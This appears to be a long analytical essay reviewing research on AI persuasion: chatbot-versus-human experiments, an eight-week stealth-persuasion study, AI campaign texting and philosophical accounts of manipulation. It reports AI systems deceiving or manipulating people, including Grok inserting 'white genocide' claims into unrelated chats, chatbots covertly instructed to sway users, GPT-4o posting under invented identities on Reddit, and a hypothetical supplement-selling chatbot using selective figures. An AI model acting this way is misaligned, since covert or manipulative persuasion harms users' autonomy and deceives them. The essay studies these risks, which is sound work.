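For several years the evidence did not support such fears. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang, who pooled 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. They found that AI and human communicators did not differ in how much they affected perceptions, attitudes or behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing what people intended to do. In work reviewed by *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?* (2024), messages from GPT-3, an early language model, raised Americans' support for policies such as a smoking ban by 2 to 4 per cent on average, but comparisons with human-written messages gave mixed results.

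Hölbling and colleagues screened 112 publications and kept seven studies, with 17,422 participants in total, that compared a language model directly with human persuaders and gave enough data to calculate an effect. The average difference between the two was close to zero, at 0.02 standard deviations. The 95 per cent confidence interval, the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from −0.05 to 0.09, so a large average advantage for either side was unlikely.

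However, the studies differed widely. One tested a short pro-vaccination message by GPT-3, and another tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a conversation about policy. About three quarters of the variation among their 12 results came from real differences between the studies rather than chance. When Hölbling and colleagues accounted for model, topic and format together, language models did about half a standard deviation better, relative to people, in conversations than in single messages. But they estimated five such differences from only 12 results, and they warn that the analysis may have fitted noise. It also ranked GPT-3 above GPT-4, which supports their warning.

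Their search ended in May 2025, so the finding of parity applies to models up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and mostly to single messages.

### Voters in three elections

In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Lin, Czarnek, Lewis and colleagues tested whether chatbots could change voters' choice of candidate before the 2024 US election and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) describes the American experiment, which randomly assigned more than 2,000 people to a chatbot that favoured either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that the pro-Trump chatbot also moved likely Harris voters towards him.

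The effects were larger in Canada and Poland than in the United States. Waldron (2026), in *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters*, writes that chatbots moved opposition voters by 10 points or more in many cases, while The Star's *Studies* (2025) gives 10 points as the upper end for Canada and Poland. David Rand, a senior author, said that about one in 10 people in Canada and Poland and one in 25 in the United States changed their voting intention, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*.

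Tadepalli estimates that these effects are several times as large as those of typical political advertisements. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck had earlier found that such advertisements had small effects across 59 randomised experiments, whatever the message, sender or audience. But the effects being compared come from separate experiments with different participants and questions.

In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people either to chat with Claude 3.7 Sonnet about a policy or to watch a campaign advertisement. Averaged over three policies, the chatbot and the advertisements had almost exactly the same effect, although the advertisements took only 30 to 60 seconds to watch. This result is evidence against any general claim that chatbots are more persuasive than advertisements. Chatbots may have a bigger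 advantage when the subject is a candidate or when the model is better.

Participants in Lin and colleagues' study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, and Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real politics. That knowledge should have put participants on their guard, which makes the result more impressive, but they had also agreed to listen, which most voters have not done.

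### AI against debaters and canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026 to test whether AI could persuade people better than skilled human persuaders. The experiments included 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 receivers, the people being persuaded. In the first three, each receiver rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100 on three questions, talked with a persuader for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral subject. Nobody told the receivers whether their partner was human. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all instructed to persuade by supplying information, the most effective strategy in a 2025 study by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues.

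The researchers tried to give the humans the best chance of matching the AI. Besides ordinary members of an online panel, they recruited the top performers from a four-round persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants. They also recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and let them choose the ten proposals they expected to argue best. The professional canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations. For each conversation, tournament winners and debaters earned a bonus of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to the AI, so a persuader who matched the AI would have earned £15.

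| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Effect compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour, about £8 per conversation, prizes up to £1,000; three hours' practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, about £8.50 per conversation, the same prizes; eight hours' paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
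| 43 of these debaters after coaching | £30 an hour, about £10 per conversation, the same prizes; eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour, the same prizes; proposals a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

AI's own effect was about 13 points. Among receivers who had opposed their proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking with AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking with human persuaders, depending on the group.

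An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each persuader in the first two experiments. The best, a coached debater, had an estimated effect 4.0 points below AI's. This method pulls extreme results towards the group's average, because each person held only a limited number of conversations. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above AI's, but chance would have produced about 16.

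Coaching helped less than the debaters might have hoped. Over two four-hour sessions they could talk to the AI that had beaten them, read its instructions and see how far each of their own earlier conversations had moved the receiver. They could also pick any point in a conversation and see what the AI would have written there. Afterwards their messages were 19 per cent longer and they made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims. Their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily have been chance. AI's lead over them shrank from 6.0 to 4.1 points. (The 6.0 compares the uncoached debaters only with AI conversations in their own experiment, while the 4.6 in the table uses AI conversations from all three.)

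### Speed, length and the number of claims

The debaters averaged 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds to write each, while AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test whether speed and length explained AI's lead, Hackenburg and colleagues limited some AI persuaders to the debaters' levels.

The delay was easy to impose, but the models kept missing their word limits. The researchers therefore reset each model's target every day:

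target = (*E* − *p* × *M*) ÷ (1 − *p*)

Here *E* is the debaters' average length, *M* is the model's average so far, and *p* is the share of the planned conversations already collected. If the goal were 51 words and a model had averaged 60 halfway through, its new target would be (51 − 0.5 × 60) ÷ 0.5 = 42 words.

The constrained AI lost 4.2 points and ended level with the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, confidence interval −1.7 to 1.6). Its conversations lasted as many turns as the unconstrained AI's, so shorter conversations cannot explain the loss.

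The most likely explanation is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims in a conversation. Unconstrained AI made about 37 such claims per conversation, and constrained AI about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, claim density accounted for 89 per cent of the variation in average persuasive effect. After controlling for claim density, the researchers found no significant difference between AI and human persuaders. Receivers' ratings also fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of the arguments and of how much they had learned by about 12 points, but reduced their enjoyment and their sense that their partner understood them by only about half as much.

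The experiment gives good evidence that AI's lead over these humans depended on how quickly and how much it wrote. The evidence that the number of claims mattered is weaker, because the researchers did not randomly vary that number alone, and the 89 per cent figure is based on only 13 averages. They also do not know why the number of claims would matter. Each claim might add a little, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that appeals to a given receiver. Receivers might also take a large number of claims as a sign of a strong case, which would be the quick route to a changed attitude described earlier.

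Accuracy mattered less than quantity. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the number of all claims, accounting for 75 per cent of the variation. Receivers were also poor at noticing falsehoods. The share of inaccurate claims barely correlated (0.05) with their feeling that their partner had lied or made things up, and they felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. This is among the most troubling results for someone worried about dangerous capabilities, since it suggests that a dishonest persuader would lose little by being wrong. Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were much less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that accuracy will depend more on the people who build and deploy the systems than on their audiences.

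When AI was held to the same message length and speed as a coached debater, it argued no better, so "superhuman persuasion" is a misleading name for what it did. The human persuaders could not paste in prepared text, as campaign workers who text voters often can, or start typing while they waited for a reply. The experiments cover only text, but AI's lead might be smaller in speech, because people talk several times faster than the debaters typed, and a spoken AI cannot talk much faster than a listener can follow.

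### Raising real money

A change of opinion may not lead to action. In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) found that talking with AI raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points. But they also found that effects on attitudes could be uncorrelated with effects on behaviour, and that conversations dense with information, which are good at changing attitudes, were less effective at prompting political action.

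For the fourth experiment in the 2026 contest between AI and human persuaders, Hackenburg and colleagues therefore changed the AI's instructions, telling Claude Opus 4.6 to give concrete facts about what individual donations to Save the Children achieve. It competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. After a median of ten minutes, receivers could give the charity any part of a £1 bonus.

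People who talked with a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more on average than the control group, and those who talked with AI gave 21.3 pence more. AI persuaded more people to donate than the canvassers did, and its donors gave larger amounts. Participants also rated AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that humans are still warmer than AI.

These were small gifts from money the participants had only just received. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36 each, and a canvasser who asks in person, with a badge and a form to sign, has advantages that a text chat removes. The result shows that AI's lead extends beyond what people say in a questionnaire, but a charity could not use it to estimate how many regular donors it would gain by replacing its canvassers.

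### Five to ten months later

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues invited all their receivers to answer again. Of those in the first three experiments, 2,782 responded, five to ten months after their conversations. In this group AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. The receivers in the fundraising experiment got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversations, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect on how much they gave.

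The remaining 1.9 points are evidence that at least some of the original change was real, since people who only wanted to please the researchers would have had little reason to keep pretending for months. The results also count against the idea that AI's fast, crowded messages produce especially shallow agreement, since 14 per cent of AI's effect lasted, compared with 5 per cent of the human persuaders' effect.

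Even so, the decay weakens the argument that one conversation gives lasting power over someone's opinions. The decay matters less just before an election, when a campaign needs a change of mind to last only until polling day. Barnes had already argued that a persuader need not convince anyone permanently if people trust it enough to come back before the effect wears off. Companions and assistants that people use every day would have the chance to renew it. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effect, and they leave that question to future research.

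### Objections and gaps

Hackenburg and colleagues list several limits. They tested only text, and rapport or a speaker's standing may count for more face to face. Their receivers had opted into a paid survey, and few people outside a study will give a persuader 14 minutes of attention. Persuaders and receivers were strangers, so AI may not be more persuasive than a doctor or friend whom the receiver already trusts. Experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might also have done better than the debaters and canvassers in the study.

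In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Linch (2026) uses "persuasion" for a broad family of abilities that includes building relationships, capturing attention and shaping what a whole public takes for granted. He distinguishes the level of a typical professional from that of the best humans, such as Bill Clinton discussing politics in person, and both from superhuman persuasion. A model can out-persuade canvassers in a short chat and still be far from the best humans at most of these abilities.

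People may also become more resistant as they learn to recognise AI persuaders. Labelling messages as AI-generated has not made them less persuasive so far, but a persuader's reputation can matter. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less persuasive at correcting economic misconceptions when people thought it was politically biased. A company that openly tilted its model towards one party might therefore lose some of the influence it hoped to gain.

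Hackenburg and colleagues note that cheap persuasion could help a small charity or a local campaign compete with richer rivals. It therefore need not strengthen those who are already powerful. The outcome depends on who gets the best systems and whom they use them on, and experiments with randomly assigned partners cannot settle either question.

The claim that AI could persuade its own auditors has the least direct evidence, because no auditors took part in these experiments. AI's lead over human persuaders was somewhat smaller among receivers who knew more about an issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed), and auditors should know the systems they examine well. They can also take a day to check 37 claims, which is not possible during a 14-minute chat. Still, receivers failed to notice false claims, so auditors have reason to check claims rather than rely on their impression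 of the conversation.

Other critics accept the experimental results but doubt that they carry over to ordinary life. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that turning this ability into real influence may be harder than showing it in a study. Tadepalli goes further, arguing that since every campaign and intelligence agency can already use these models, there should by now be signs of their success if they were as powerful outside the laboratory as inside it.

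## The view that reach, not skill, limits AI influence

Tadepalli argues that AIs can out-debate people but can't make them listen. In most experiments on AI persuasion, researchers pay participants to listen. Sceptics say that few persuasive conversations with AI start outside a study, so a model that beats debaters and canvassers in a 14-minute chat may still have little influence over an electorate.

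In 1992 the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and then accepting or rejecting it. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, which compared Claude with campaign advertisements, applies this division to chatbots. Campaigns spend heavily on the first step, through advertising, phone banks and door-to-door visits, while experiments skip it by putting the message in front of participants. Tadepalli adds that people who sign up for a study probably hold their views less firmly than most, and tend to trust the AI by default. Ethan Porter, who researches disinformation at George Washington University, told The Spokesman-Review that outside experiments "it's going to be very hard to persuade people even to engage".

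Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. In his view, getting someone's attention is difficult, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He thinks these limits apply to both helpful and harmful persuasion, so a chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory still has to reach believers who are willing to talk to it.

The evidence that settled views resist persuasion is mixed. Kalla and Broockman (2018) analysed 49 field experiments and found that campaign contact had minimal persuasive effects in American general elections. But in experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI shifted, for a while, the views of people who disagreed with the position it argued for. The sceptics' better argument is therefore that attention is scarce.

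### Multiplying the steps

The argument amounts to a multiplication:

opinions changed = people reached × share who engage × effect per conversation

If very few people engage, the result is small however skilled the model is. The framework study put numbers on each step. Its researchers ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms offering $1 for a conversation with a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 102 wrote at least one message and 73 wrote at least two, which is 0.88 per cent. For the effect per conversation, the researchers assumed five percentage points. In their own experiment, a conversation had raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 points immediately and about five points five weeks later. If the same advertisement reached 130 million Americans, roughly half of all adults, the result would be:

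130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000 votes

That is one vote for about every 2,300 people who saw the advertisement.

The figure of 73 has since been repeated widely without some of its context. Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026), a Chinese commentary on a feature in *Science*, summarises the result by saying that only 73 of 8,000 people were willing to talk politics with an AI. The 8,000 had scrolled past an advertisement, which many may not have read, and nobody had asked them whether they were willing. The 73 also excludes 29 people who wrote one message and stopped. The figure measures the response to one small advertising campaign, which cost $96 plus $168 in gift cards. A university sponsored it, which may have drawn more replies than a political campaign would.

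The researchers also estimated what each extra vote would cost.

| Route | Cost per conversation or viewing | Cost per vote | Votes available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta advertisement, no payment to users | $3.68 | $74 | not estimated |
| Meta advertisement offering $1 | $2.64 | $53 | 57,000 from 130 million adults |
| Prolific, a paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 | 5,500 from 110,000 users |
| YouTube advertisement that viewers cannot skip | $0.05 | $100 | 21,000 from 42 million viewers in a month |

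Chatbots look cheaper here partly because the researchers assumed that chatbots would keep their full effect in the real world, while advertisements would keep only 1 per cent of the effect measured in a survey. That was the lowest estimate from the 12 academics and campaign practitioners they asked, and the median was 14 per cent. With the median, a YouTube advertisement would cost about $7 per vote and bring in 294,000 votes a month. That may be too generous, since it is based on the effect of a three-minute video and most political advertisements are much shorter. Still, the sceptics' case is stronger than the table suggests.

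Newer models have a larger effect per conversation. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models outperformed standard campaign advertisements, with the Claude models the most persuasive. This replaces the earlier finding that chatbots and advertisements were about equal. But even if the effect per conversation doubled, the Meta campaign would gain about 115,000 votes from 130 million people, or fewer than one in a thousand.

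### Eight weeks of stealth persuasion

A company that runs a popular chatbot doesn't need to advertise to start conversations, because people already use the chatbot every day. In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations about subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. A more careful company might have its chatbot raise a political subject only when it was relevant to the conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested this approach with 3,160 people.

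The researchers built their own chatbot platform, with web search, file uploads and voice, which ran on DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. Even with payment, it reached few people. They emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, and 4,423 enrolled, fewer than one in a thousand. For four weeks, participants got used to the platform by doing paid tasks on it, such as planning a trip or checking political claims. Those who already used another AI could transfer their preferences. Average trust in the platform rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

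The researchers then randomly divided the 3,160 active users into three groups. For eight weeks, the 1,422 people in the stealth group used a chatbot with a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone. The 1,106 people in the control group used the same chatbot without the instruction. The remaining 632 also used it without the instruction, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income in the final survey.

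Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected it to be easy to argue about. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it relates to jobs, money and automation, which people already discuss. They instructed the chatbot to raise the subject at most once per conversation, in one or two sentences, and only where it fitted naturally. A second model deleted any closing paragraph in which the mention seemed forced.

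In the final survey, everyone answered three questions about basic income, had a short chat and answered the questions again. In the chat, the overt group heard arguments against their views, while the other two groups talked about autumn. The first set of answers measures the effect of eight weeks of stealth persuasion. The overt group had not yet heard any argument, so the researchers added it to the control group for this comparison, which covered 2,566 people. The second set measures the effect of the overt conversation by comparing the overt group with the control group alone (1,406 people).

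Eight weeks of stealth persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or 0.05 points on the five-point scale, while a single overt conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 0.49 points. Velez and colleagues also treated support for a $1,500 monthly payment as a vote in a hypothetical referendum. By that measure, support rose by one percentage point with stealth persuasion and by 21 with the overt conversation.

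The stealth effect is barely distinguishable from zero. Its confidence interval runs from just below zero to 0.069, and it is statistically significant because the researchers had committed in advance to testing for movement in only one direction. The interval for the referendum runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Across seven weekly surveys, there was no detectable effect and no sign of one building over time.

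### Why so few people met the argument

After five weeks, only a third of the stealth group had encountered basic income, though the researchers had expected almost everyone to. People mostly used the chatbot for other things. Economic problems came up in 1.8 per cent of conversations and everyday matters of money and work in 4.5 per cent. Even in conversations that a classifier judged suitable, the chatbot mentioned basic income only about 11 per cent of the time. Arguments against basic income were also harder to work into conversations than arguments for it.

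Velez and colleagues then added an economics story to the platform's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60 per cent of the stealth group had seen basic income mentioned at least once, but 44 per cent had seen an argument for the side the chatbot was supposed to take, because some mentions only described the policy or hedged. A company that wanted to influence views on immigration or abortion would have had even fewer chances, as these subjects came up in 0.3 and 0.04 per cent of conversations respectively.

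Low exposure explains only part of the result. Assignment to the stealth group raised the share of people who met the intended argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the overall effect by that share gives an estimate for those who met the argument because of their assignment:

0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 standard deviations

This is about a fifth of the overt conversation's effect. If exposure had been the only obstacle, the stealth group would have moved by about 0.18 (0.51 × 0.36). So limited exposure roughly halved the effect, and something else cut what remained by about four fifths.

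One likely cause is that a stealthy argument has to be short. In a stealth conversation, the sentences that named basic income totaled a median of 54 words, compared with 212 words from the chatbot in the overt one. A few remarks in a conversation about job applications cannot supply the long series of facts that seems to make AI persuasive in experiments. More remarks did not obviously help either. Participants whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for the argument saw it 2.4 times as often as those with the fewest, but their views moved no further.

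Timing probably contributed too. The researchers measured the overt effect immediately after the conversation, while many people in the stealth group had last encountered the argument days or weeks earlier. Among people who had an opening for the subject in the 24 hours before the final survey, the effect of being in the stealth group was 0.099. These people were not randomly selected, so this result is only weak evidence that timing mattered.

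A pilot study on the same platform shows that a hidden instruction can change attitudes when people have a reason to discuss the subject. For about a week in July, the researchers paid two groups of participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which argued to one group that social media benefits mental health and gave the other a balanced account. The slanted version moved attitudes by 0.17 standard deviations. The difference was 0.10 three weeks later and too small to detect after nine weeks. Hidden instructions may therefore be more dangerous on questions that people bring to an assistant themselves.

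Velez and colleagues also argue that a company would lose users by making such an effort. People in the stealth group were slightly more likely than the control group to call the platform biased, and slightly less willing to recommend it or keep using it, by about 0.13 points on a five-point scale. But they trusted the platform about as much and sent about as many messages, so the commercial damage seems small when the persuasion is this restrained. The overt chat had about 12 times as large an effect as the stealth one on whether people thought the assistant was trying to persuade them.

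### AI texting in the 2026 midterms

Campaigns don't have users who come to them, so they have to start conversations themselves. In the 2026 US midterm elections, a growing number tried to do so by text message. NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026) reports that a human almost always writes the first text, and the AI takes over if the voter replies. One supplier, Convos, advises campaigns to open with a sentence, an introduction and a question. Its chatbot answers replies within 30 seconds, using material such as the candidate's website and past remarks. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* describes Ace Parsi, a Democrat running for Congress in West Virginia, who called himself "personally pretty against AI" but used the chatbots because they could listen to more voters than his staff could.

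The best-documented case came before the midterms, in Wisconsin's Supreme Court election that April. Defend Our Courts, a group that supported the liberal judge Chris Taylor, used Convos to text voters it had identified as undecided. According to Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026), more than 1.1 million people received messages and over 10,000, or about 0.9 per cent, responded. Almost exactly the same share engaged with the $1 advertisement on Meta. If each response led to a conversation as effective as the framework study assumed, the campaign would have gained about 500 votes.

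Taylor won easily. KSL's *Political campaigns are using AI to talk you into voting for candidates* suggests that Convos helped "get her across the finish line", but offers no evidence that the texts changed any votes.

Other response rates are similar or somewhat higher. Tadepalli cites a campaign that told CBS News 1.7 per cent of the voters it targeted had replied, and 10 to 20 per cent of those had stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia of Vector Political, another supplier, told NPR that about 5 to 10 per cent of people respond. He also said the firm had sent 2.5 million texts and had 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about one conversation for every 100 texts. Both figures could be right if the firm texts people several times or doesn't count very short exchanges as conversations.

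None of these figures measures persuasion, because people who reply may already support the candidate or want to complain. To measure persuasion, a campaign would have to withhold the texts from a random half of its list as a control group. The suppliers say many of their clients don't want to discuss the technology publicly, which makes such a test less likely to be published. Campaigns may also value the texts because the chatbots record what voters care about, which can shape later messages.

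Because there are no direct tests, Tadepalli looks for signs of AI persuasion in the election results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90 per cent of that. He reasons that effective advertisements should have produced a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed, but polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

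This is weak evidence about conversational AI. The money was spent on advertisements, which voters cannot talk to, and Republicans might have done worse without them. Polls are also wrong for many reasons. A polling error of four points would hide an effect of one point in either direction, and the polls would already have included any voters persuaded earlier in the campaign.

Tadepalli also points to foreign influence operations. In OpenAI's first report on operations that used ChatGPT, none of the five scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far such efforts spread. Many such operations had ChatGPT write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. These cases fit the reach argument because the operators couldn't find readers for the text they could so easily produce. But OpenAI can report only the operations it catches, and its first report covers models far weaker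 than those of 2026.

### The University of Zurich's Reddit experiment

Users of r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, post an opinion and ask others to talk them out of it. In 2025 it emerged that researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used GPT-4o to post arguments there from several anonymous accounts.

Linch reports that the accounts ranked at the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds. OpenAI had earlier paid people to rate similar arguments by GPT-4o, and placed it at about the 78th percentile. The Reddit result is more informative because it reflects changed minds instead of ratings. It suggests that a model can be very persuasive in public, among people who do not know they are talking to a machine, once somebody has asked for an argument.

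The result has limited bearing on voters in general. The forum attracts people who are willing to change their minds, and a ranking among its users does not measure how far opinions moved compared with a control group. The accounts also used false identities, including a rape victim, a trauma counsellor specialising in abuse, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. Readers may have responded more to the invented experience than to the argument.

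The experiment was a serious ethical failure. The forum's users had not agreed to take part, so they could not refuse or withdraw, and some read false accounts of rape and abuse written to change their opinions. The researchers scrapped the study after a public backlash. Velez and colleagues also concealed which view their chatbot would argue for, but their participants had consented to a study they knew might expose them to persuasive information.

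Linch argues that the deception makes the Zurich result more realistic, because anyone using AI for illegitimate persuasion would probably lie too. That is a fair point about how to interpret the evidence, but it does not excuse how the researchers obtained it.

### Replies to the sceptics

Even a small effect can decide a close contest. George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes in 2000. Under generous assumptions, the Wisconsin texts might have gained about that many. The provider of a popular assistant could reach far more people than any texting campaign. If 20 million voters used an assistant that shifted one vote in a hundred, it would shift 200,000 votes. Velez and colleagues accept that effects of the size they found could matter in a close election. But their one-point estimate is also compatible with no effect, and the researchers expect opinions to shift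 less on a polarised issue or in a prominent election than on basic income.

Their experiment also tested only one issue on one platform. A determined company could train its model to be more persuasive instead of just adding an instruction, draw on slanted sources, or push a general political leaning across many subjects. A general leaning would create more opportunities to influence users, but it would also give outsiders more chances to detect the bias by repeatedly asking the chatbot the same questions. Four weeks is also a short time to come to trust an assistant. The stealth effect was larger among participants who trusted the platform (0.060 standard deviations, against 0.021 among the rest), but the difference could easily have been due to chance.

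Other features of the study made persuasion easier than it would be in ordinary life. The researchers paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and steered them towards economic subjects. They estimate that exposure would have taken another 11 weeks to reach the same level without the added news story and suggested topics.

The share of people who engage could also rise if voters start asking chatbots for political advice, though few do so far. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis of 250,000 American conversations with Claude in the last week of September 2026, about five weeks before the midterms. Elections or voting came up in 0.51 per cent of them, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01 per cent, or roughly 25 conversations. On the researchers' own platform, 0.74 per cent of conversations concerned the midterms.

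When an assistant has millions of users, even a small percentage of them can be many people. Velez and colleagues expect that people who raise politics with a chatbot are mostly the politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. That seems likely for people who want to discuss the news. But someone who asks a chatbot how to vote may be undecided, and she is already giving the chatbot attention that a campaign would have to buy.

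## The view that the wrong lies in manipulation

According to this view, a chatbot can wrong someone even if it talks to few people and barely changes their minds, because it matters how a persuader changes a mind, not only how far. One chatbot might sell a vitamin tablet by explaining a clinical trial, and another by making parents feel they have neglected their children. If both sold the same number of tablets, an experiment that measured only sales would find no difference between them, even though only the second manipulated its customers.

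Philosophers agree more readily on examples of manipulation than on a definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) lists guilt trips, peer pressure, nagging, exaggeration and making people doubt their own judgement. Some of these work by trickery and others by pressure, and it is hard to find one feature they all share.

The main accounts also disagree about borderline cases. Suppose a health shop has instructed its chatbot to sell a bone supplement, and a 62-year-old woman asks the chatbot about it. The chatbot tells her how many people of her age die within a year of breaking a hip, and how many can never live alone again. Every figure is true, but the chatbot doesn't mention that the supplement would reduce her own risk only slightly.

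### Hidden influence, faulty states of mind and indifference

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence that exploits a weakness in how a person makes decisions. The influence is hidden in that she is unaware of it and could not easily become aware of it. This account suits online life well, because an app can infer when a user is tired or lonely and time its offers to those moments without her finding out.

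By this definition, the supplement chatbot probably doesn't manipulate its customer. She can see the figures and feel that they frighten her, and she knows that shops want to sell things. It would count as manipulation if the chatbot had worked out from her earlier questions that she was afraid of falling, and had picked its figures for that reason.

The usual objection is that manipulation can be open. A teenager who nags his parents for a phone hides nothing, and people tend to notice a guilt trip, yet both are standard examples of manipulation. Some philosophers, including Radim Belohrad, reply that manipulators hide their real intention. This would cover a chatbot that posed as an impartial adviser, but not the teenager, whose intention is as obvious as his method.

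Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that apply to them. A belief falls short if it is false, and an emotion if it does not suit the situation. Attention falls short if it is fixed on something less relevant to the choice. The supplement chatbot may make its customer more afraid than her own risk warrants, even though it gives her no false figures. It also draws her attention to how bad a broken hip would be, when she needs to know how much the supplement would help.

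If she already had brittle bones and the supplement worked well, the same figures might make her fear proportionate to the danger, and they would not be manipulative under Noggle's account. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly says that graphic warnings against smoking are not obviously manipulative, even when they give smokers no new information.

Philosophers who favour this approach disagree about whose standards count. In 1996, Noggle held that manipulators must regard the state of mind they are trying to produce as faulty. Shop staff who sincerely overrated the supplement would therefore be mistaken but not manipulative. Jason Hanna uses an objective standard, so their sincerity would not excuse them.

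Nagging also fits poorly into Noggle's original account, because it need not give anyone a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. In 2025 he widened the account to cover any influence that works by inducing a mistake, including the mistake of acting against one's better judgement. A parent who buys a phone just to end the nagging may be making that mistake. Critics doubt that pressure always works this way, since giving in can be sensible.

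Klenk accepts in *(Online) Manipulation* that manipulation is sometimes overt, and he defines manipulators by their disregard for whether their method reveals any reasons to the person they influence. He first called this disregard carelessness, but that word suggested laziness, and a manipulator may plan with great care, so he calls it indifference in *Rethinking Manipulation*. He gives the example of people who share fake news to show which group they belong to, choosing stories for what they signal.

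If the supplement chatbot uses frightening figures because they increase sales, it manipulates its customer by Klenk's definition. This holds even if the figures give her a good reason to buy, because the chatbot would have used them whether or not they did. The definition explains why people distrust a salesman who turns out to be right. But it also covers much ordinary advertising, and perhaps a barrister who picks whichever true argument is most likely to win.

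Shlomo Cohen doubts that any strict definition will work and treats manipulation as a matter of degree, with some cases closer than others to the clearest examples. Anne Barnhill suggests that applied ethics can often manage without a definition by finding the feature that prompted the complaint and asking whether that feature is a problem. In the supplement case, the feature is the missing sentence about how little the product helps.

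### Can a system without intentions manipulate?

Philosophers developed most of these accounts for people, who have intentions. Werner (2024), in *Influencer-Centered Accounts of Manipulation*, calls Noggle's account the most significant recent effort to clarify the concept. Noggle's account requires an agent who influences someone intentionally. If a chatbot has no intentions, then on this account it cannot manipulate anyone, however it treats them.

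One answer is to look for the intention in the people behind the system. McKenna (2025), in *Sophistry on steroids?*, assumes that AI has no mental states and treats it as a technology of persuasion, like radio or television, so that the persuader is whoever supplies it. Fogg said much the same about calorie counters and video games. This works better when a shop tells its chatbot to frighten customers than when the shop asks only for sales and the model generates the frightening figures itself. McKenna recognises that suppliers may not know which reasons their system gives, and suggests it may be enough that they intend it to persuade people by some reasons or other. The same reasoning could make a shop responsible for manipulation it never planned, but only by stretching what it intended.

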